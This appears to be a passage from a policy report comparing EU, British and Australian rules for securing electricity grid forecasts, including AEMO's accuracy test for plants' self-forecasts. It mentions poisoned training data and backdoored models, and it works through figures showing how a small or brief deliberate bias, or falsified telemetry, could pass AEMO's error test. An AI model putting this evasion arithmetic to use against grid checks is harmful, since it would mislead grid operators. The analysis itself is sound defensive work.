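ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, recommended provisional, non-binding thresholds in *Provisional Electricity Cybersecurity Impact Index (ECII)*. In Germany and France, a process is high-impact above 1,500 MW and critical-impact above 3,000 MW. The high-impact threshold is 1,000 MW in Spain and Poland. In Ireland, the thresholds are 500 MW for high-impact and 700 MW for critical-impact.

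A company must consider how much power an attack on the process could affect, assuming the attacker gets past every preventive measure and fully controls the data. If an attacker lowers a forecast of 21,200 MW by 1,200 MW and the company counts only that error, the forecast is high-impact in Spain but not in Germany. But the worst-case assumption suggests counting the largest error an attacker could cause, or even the whole load the forecast covers. A national operator's forecast would then be critical-impact in most of Europe, provided it supports a process on the EU's list.

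The code also applies to a "critical ICT service provider," a company whose computing service is necessary for one of these processes and could cause serious disruption if compromised. When a grid company outsources a process, ENTSO-E recommends giving the provider the same classification as that process. A forecasting vendor could therefore have security duties of its own, even if it is based outside the EU. In the United States, section 215 would normally not cover the same vendor.

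Authorities can also count companies together if one attack could affect all of them. For example, five companies that each fall below a threshold could exceed it as a group if they use the same forecasting product. The US standards have no such rule for shared vendors.

The European Commission's code describes supply chain controls in more detail than CIP-013 does. The planned minimum controls cover:

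- background checks on suppliers' staff with sensitive access
- the buyer's right to audit how the supplier designs and develops the product
- security updates throughout the product's life
- criteria for using more than one supplier

Much of this list consists of recommendations that companies must "take into account" when they sign contracts, so it is less binding than it first appears. Critical-impact companies have a firmer duty to verify that the products they buy for critical uses meet their security specifications, either through a European certificate or through their own checks. FERC dropped a similar duty, to check vendors' answers, in 2025. Verification would still not reveal a backdoored model unless the buyer's specifications covered training.

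Companies must report a serious cyberattack within four hours of realizing that it is reportable. The national authority then has 24 hours to pass an anonymized account to other high- and critical-impact companies in its country. The account could warn a vendor's other customers, whereas a US report on form DOE-417 may stay within DOE.

Most of these duties will not apply for some time. Authorities have until June 13, 2028, to tell companies that the code covers them, and companies have another year to submit their first risk reports. During the transition, companies can apply the code voluntarily, according to ENTSO-E's *Network Code on Cybersecurity*. The reporting duty also depends on a scale for classifying attacks, which may need the results of an EU-wide risk assessment.

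### The Cyber Resilience Act binds software makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) requires manufacturers to make their products secure, whereas CIP-013 requires buyers to ask about a product's security. The Act applies to most software sold in the EU, including a forecasting program that a utility installs on its own server. The manufacturer must fix security flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. The manufacturer must also protect data, programs and settings from unauthorized changes.

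From September 11, 2026, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027.

A vendor that only sends finished forecasts probably falls outside the Act, because it sells a service and not a software product. The Act does cover remote computing that a product needs in order to work, such as a server that runs the model behind an installed program. Even a compliant product could still use a false temperature from a weather company.

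### Britain relies on guidance and a general duty

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public company, balances Britain's grid under a license from the energy regulator, Ofgem. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) is more specific about forecasting than any of the EU laws. It discusses predictions of electricity use and renewable output, and suggests using several models and methods together. It warns of poisoned training data and tells companies to secure the places where they collect data, such as weather stations. It treats a trained model as a data asset that needs protection, and recommends keeping versions of datasets and records of where data came from.

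Ofgem's guidance describes good practice and creates no new rules, and Ofgem considers its existing framework adequate for AI. But a regulated company cannot use AI as an excuse for breaking its license conditions, and Ofgem can fine it up to 10% of its turnover. Under the guidance, a company also cannot outsource responsibility, the same principle FERC applies to contractors. A forecasting vendor working for NESO would therefore answer to NESO, and Ofgem would normally deal only with NESO.

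The trade association Energy UK (2025) called an earlier draft of Ofgem's AI guidance too prescriptive and objected to its expectation that companies designate an AI officer. The current version asks companies only to consider the benefits of appointing someone. Other respondents raised the responsibilities of third parties and unlicensed companies, according to Ofgem's *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*. Ofgem revised the text in response, but guidance cannot extend Ofgem's legal powers to a vendor.

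In Britain, the binding security duty comes from the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Operators of essential services, including large electricity companies, must manage risks to the computer systems their service relies on. The regulations cover the data in those systems as well as the devices. If NESO relies on a forecasting model to balance the grid, the duty can therefore extend to that model, whether it forecasts five minutes or a day ahead. As with NIS2, the company has to decide what protection is proportionate.

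The reporting duty is narrower. An operator must report within 72 hours any incident that significantly affects the continuity of its service. Three evenings of expensive emergency power with no outages would probably not qualify.

### What the British bill would change

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which has passed the House of Commons, would update the 2018 regulations. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reported that the House of Lords would begin the bill's committee stage on September 1, 2026, and that the bill should become law late that year. Most of its duties would not take effect until about 2028, because ministers must first write detailed regulations.

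The UK bill would extend cyber security regulation to data centers, managed service providers, large load controllers and "designated critical suppliers," according to Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*. Under the bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a direct supplier to an essential service if a cyber incident there could disrupt the service and seriously affect the economy or daily life.

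A forecasting vendor could meet that test if NESO depended on its product, but probably would not if its forecast were one of several that NESO compares. A weather company that sells only to the forecasting vendor would have no direct link to NESO, so the regulator could not designate it on the basis of those sales, even though an attacker could affect NESO's forecast through the weather company's data.

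A managed service provider looks after its customers' computer systems, so the category would fit a vendor that maintains a forecasting server inside NESO's network better than one that only sends a file. The large load controller category might cover a company that forecasts demand and controls many batteries or car chargers.

In June 2026, the Commons voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Two months later, the United States declared its emergency over foreign-produced grid equipment.

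### Australia's critical infrastructure law

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 places duties on the "responsible entity" for each critical asset. These assets include major networks and power plants, as well as the systems that the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) needs to run the market securely. AEMO balances the grid and sends plants dispatch instructions.

A responsible entity must keep a written program for managing risks to its asset, including cyber and supply chain risks, and its board must approve a yearly report. The program covers any hazard that could seriously affect the asset, with no 15-minute limit, so a false day-ahead forecast could be one of the risks AEMO has to manage.

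Amendments passed in 2024 also extended the Act to some systems that store business-critical data. An archive of past load and weather data could qualify if the responsible entity operates it and an attack on it could harm the main asset. North America's CIP standards often would not cover the same archive.

The entity must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if the incident seriously disrupts an essential service, or within 72 hours if it has a lesser effect on the asset. Harm to the asset's integrity or reliability can be enough, so a tampered forecast might be reportable even if no one lost power.

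The Act can impose duties directly on a vendor whose main business is storing or processing data, if the vendor handles business-critical data for a responsible entity. A cloud provider fits this description better than a forecasting company, which could argue that its main product is the forecast.

### How AEMO tests plants' own forecasts

AEMO forecasts the output of large wind and solar plants for each five-minute dispatch interval. Owners have been able to submit their own forecasts since a trial began in 2018, and AEMO uses these in dispatch if they are at least as accurate as its own. AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023) describes the accuracy test.

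AEMO first collects the plant's forecasts for at least eight weeks without using them. It then calculates two measures of error for the plant's forecast and for its own:

mean absolute error = average of |forecast − actual|

root mean squared error = √(average of (forecast − actual)²)

The second measure gives more weight to large misses. The plant's forecast must match or beat AEMO's on both.

| Stage | What the forecast must do | If it fails |
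|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Arrive at least 10 seconds before the interval starts, for at least 95% of intervals | AEMO checks again a week later |
| Enough data | Provide usable results for at least 60% of intervals | AEMO checks again a week later |
| Accuracy before use | Have errors no larger than AEMO's on both measures, over 8 to 16 weeks | AEMO keeps using its own forecast and tests again each week |
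| Accuracy during use | Pass both measures over the past one, four or eight weeks | AEMO stops using the forecast until it passes a later weekly test |
| Control-room check | Avoid gross errors that cause, or could cause, market or security problems | AEMO can stop using it immediately |

Once a forecast is in use, it needs to pass in only one of the three periods. A shorter period lets a recently improved model qualify quickly, while longer ones include more kinds of weather. When AEMO rejects a plant's forecast, dispatch automatically falls back on AEMO's own forecast.

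AEMO deals only with the plant's owner, even if a vendor produces the forecast. The owner decides which vendors can submit forecasts on its behalf, according to AEMO's *Participant Forecasting*. AEMO also expects each submission to identify the model that produced it. That would help an investigator, although a retrained model might keep its old identifier.

### Would the test catch deliberate bias?

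It would catch a large bias that lasted for weeks, but it could easily miss a small or brief one. Suppose the errors in a 200 MW wind farm's forecast, before any tampering, average zero and have a standard deviation of 6 MW, while the errors in AEMO's have a standard deviation of 8 MW. An intruder at the farm's vendor then raises every forecast by 5 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve, the results are as follows.

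| Forecast | Mean absolute error (MW) | Root mean squared error (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| AEMO's | 6.38 | 8.00 |
| The farm's, before tampering | 4.79 | 6.00 |
| The farm's, raised by 5 MW | 6.36 | 7.81 |

The tampered forecast still passes, because a vendor whose forecasts are more accurate than AEMO's has room to hide a bias. If the same vendor served 40 such farms, the combined bias would be 200 MW. Neither measure shows whether errors were too high or too low. An average that kept the plus and minus signs would expose this attack quickly, because errors in an untampered forecast would mostly cancel over the 2,016 intervals in a week.

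A short attack can also pass. If the intruder raises the forecast by 60 MW for two hours, the root mean squared error is about 8.9 MW for that week, which fails, but only about 6.8 MW over four weeks, so the farm passes. The control room might notice the error sooner, but the weekly test would not stop the attack.

The test also depends on data from the plant. AEMO normally takes the "actual" output from the plant's telemetry, so falsified readings could corrupt both the forecast and the figure AEMO checks it against. When AEMO has told a plant to produce less than it could, the test uses the plant's estimate of what it could have produced, so an owner who wanted to hide a bias could supply an estimate that matches the biased forecast.

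Some evidence suggests that some Australian plant owners have deliberately biased their forecasts. Plants there pay part of the cost of keeping the grid's frequency steady, and their share depends partly on how far they depart from their dispatch targets. WattClarity's April 2023 analysis, *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance*, describes periods when some owners appeared to reduce these charges by setting their forecasts too high or too low.

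WattClarity expected AEMO to reject many forecasts when it resumed automatic rejections on February 28, 2023, partly because AEMO's own forecasts had improved by more than 10%. Rejections did not surge, perhaps because most of the plants' forecasts were better than AEMO's, or because any bias was too small or brief to fail the test. Either way, passing the test is not good evidence that a forecast is honest.

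### Comparison with North America

| | North America | European Union | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The registered grid company | The grid company, and in some cases the vendor | NESO and other operators of essential services | The responsible entity, and the plant's owner for a self-forecast |
| Does the law reach a forecasting model? | Yes, if its computer meets the 15-minute test or shares a protected system or network | Yes in general terms under NIS2. The network code depends on megawatts, and the AI Act is debatable | Yes, if an essential service relies on it | Yes in general terms. AEMO's procedure tests only five-minute forecasts from plants |
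| Does it bind the vendor? | Normally no | Yes for makers of installed software, and for critical service providers once authorities identify them | Normally no, but the bill would allow it for critical suppliers | Only some companies that store or process data |
| Does anyone have to test the forecast's accuracy? | No reliability standard requires it | Only if the AI Act treats it as high-risk | No, though Ofgem recommends testing | AEMO tests plants' forecasts before and during use |
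| When do the main vendor duties start? | None planned | December 2027 for most software duties, and later for the network code | About 2028, if the bill passes | Already in force for the companies covered |

### Does any approach work better?

Nobody appears to have compared how well these regulatory systems protect forecasts. Researchers cannot count successful attacks under each set of rules because there is no confirmed case of someone tampering with a forecast to mislead a grid operator. The EU's most relevant duties have not yet taken effect, so their results cannot be measured either.

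The EU's cybersecurity agency ranks electricity among the most mature sectors for cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA identifies risk zone sectors in EU cybersecurity assessment* (2026). That ranking compares industries within the EU, not Europe with North America, and does not assess forecasting separately. The EU's energy regulators' agency, ACER, has published guidance on indicators that will track serious cyberattacks on electricity companies. The indicators could eventually provide better evidence, but only if companies recognize a false forecast as an attack.

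The most direct evidence comes from Australia, but it concerns accuracy rather than security. In January 2022, AEMO reduced the required share of usable intervals from 80% to 60%, which let more plants' forecasts into dispatch sooner. AEMO (2022) reported that dispatch results improved. This supports testing outside forecasts against an independent one and using whichever performs better, but it does not show that the test would stop an attacker who knew how AEMO calculates the score.
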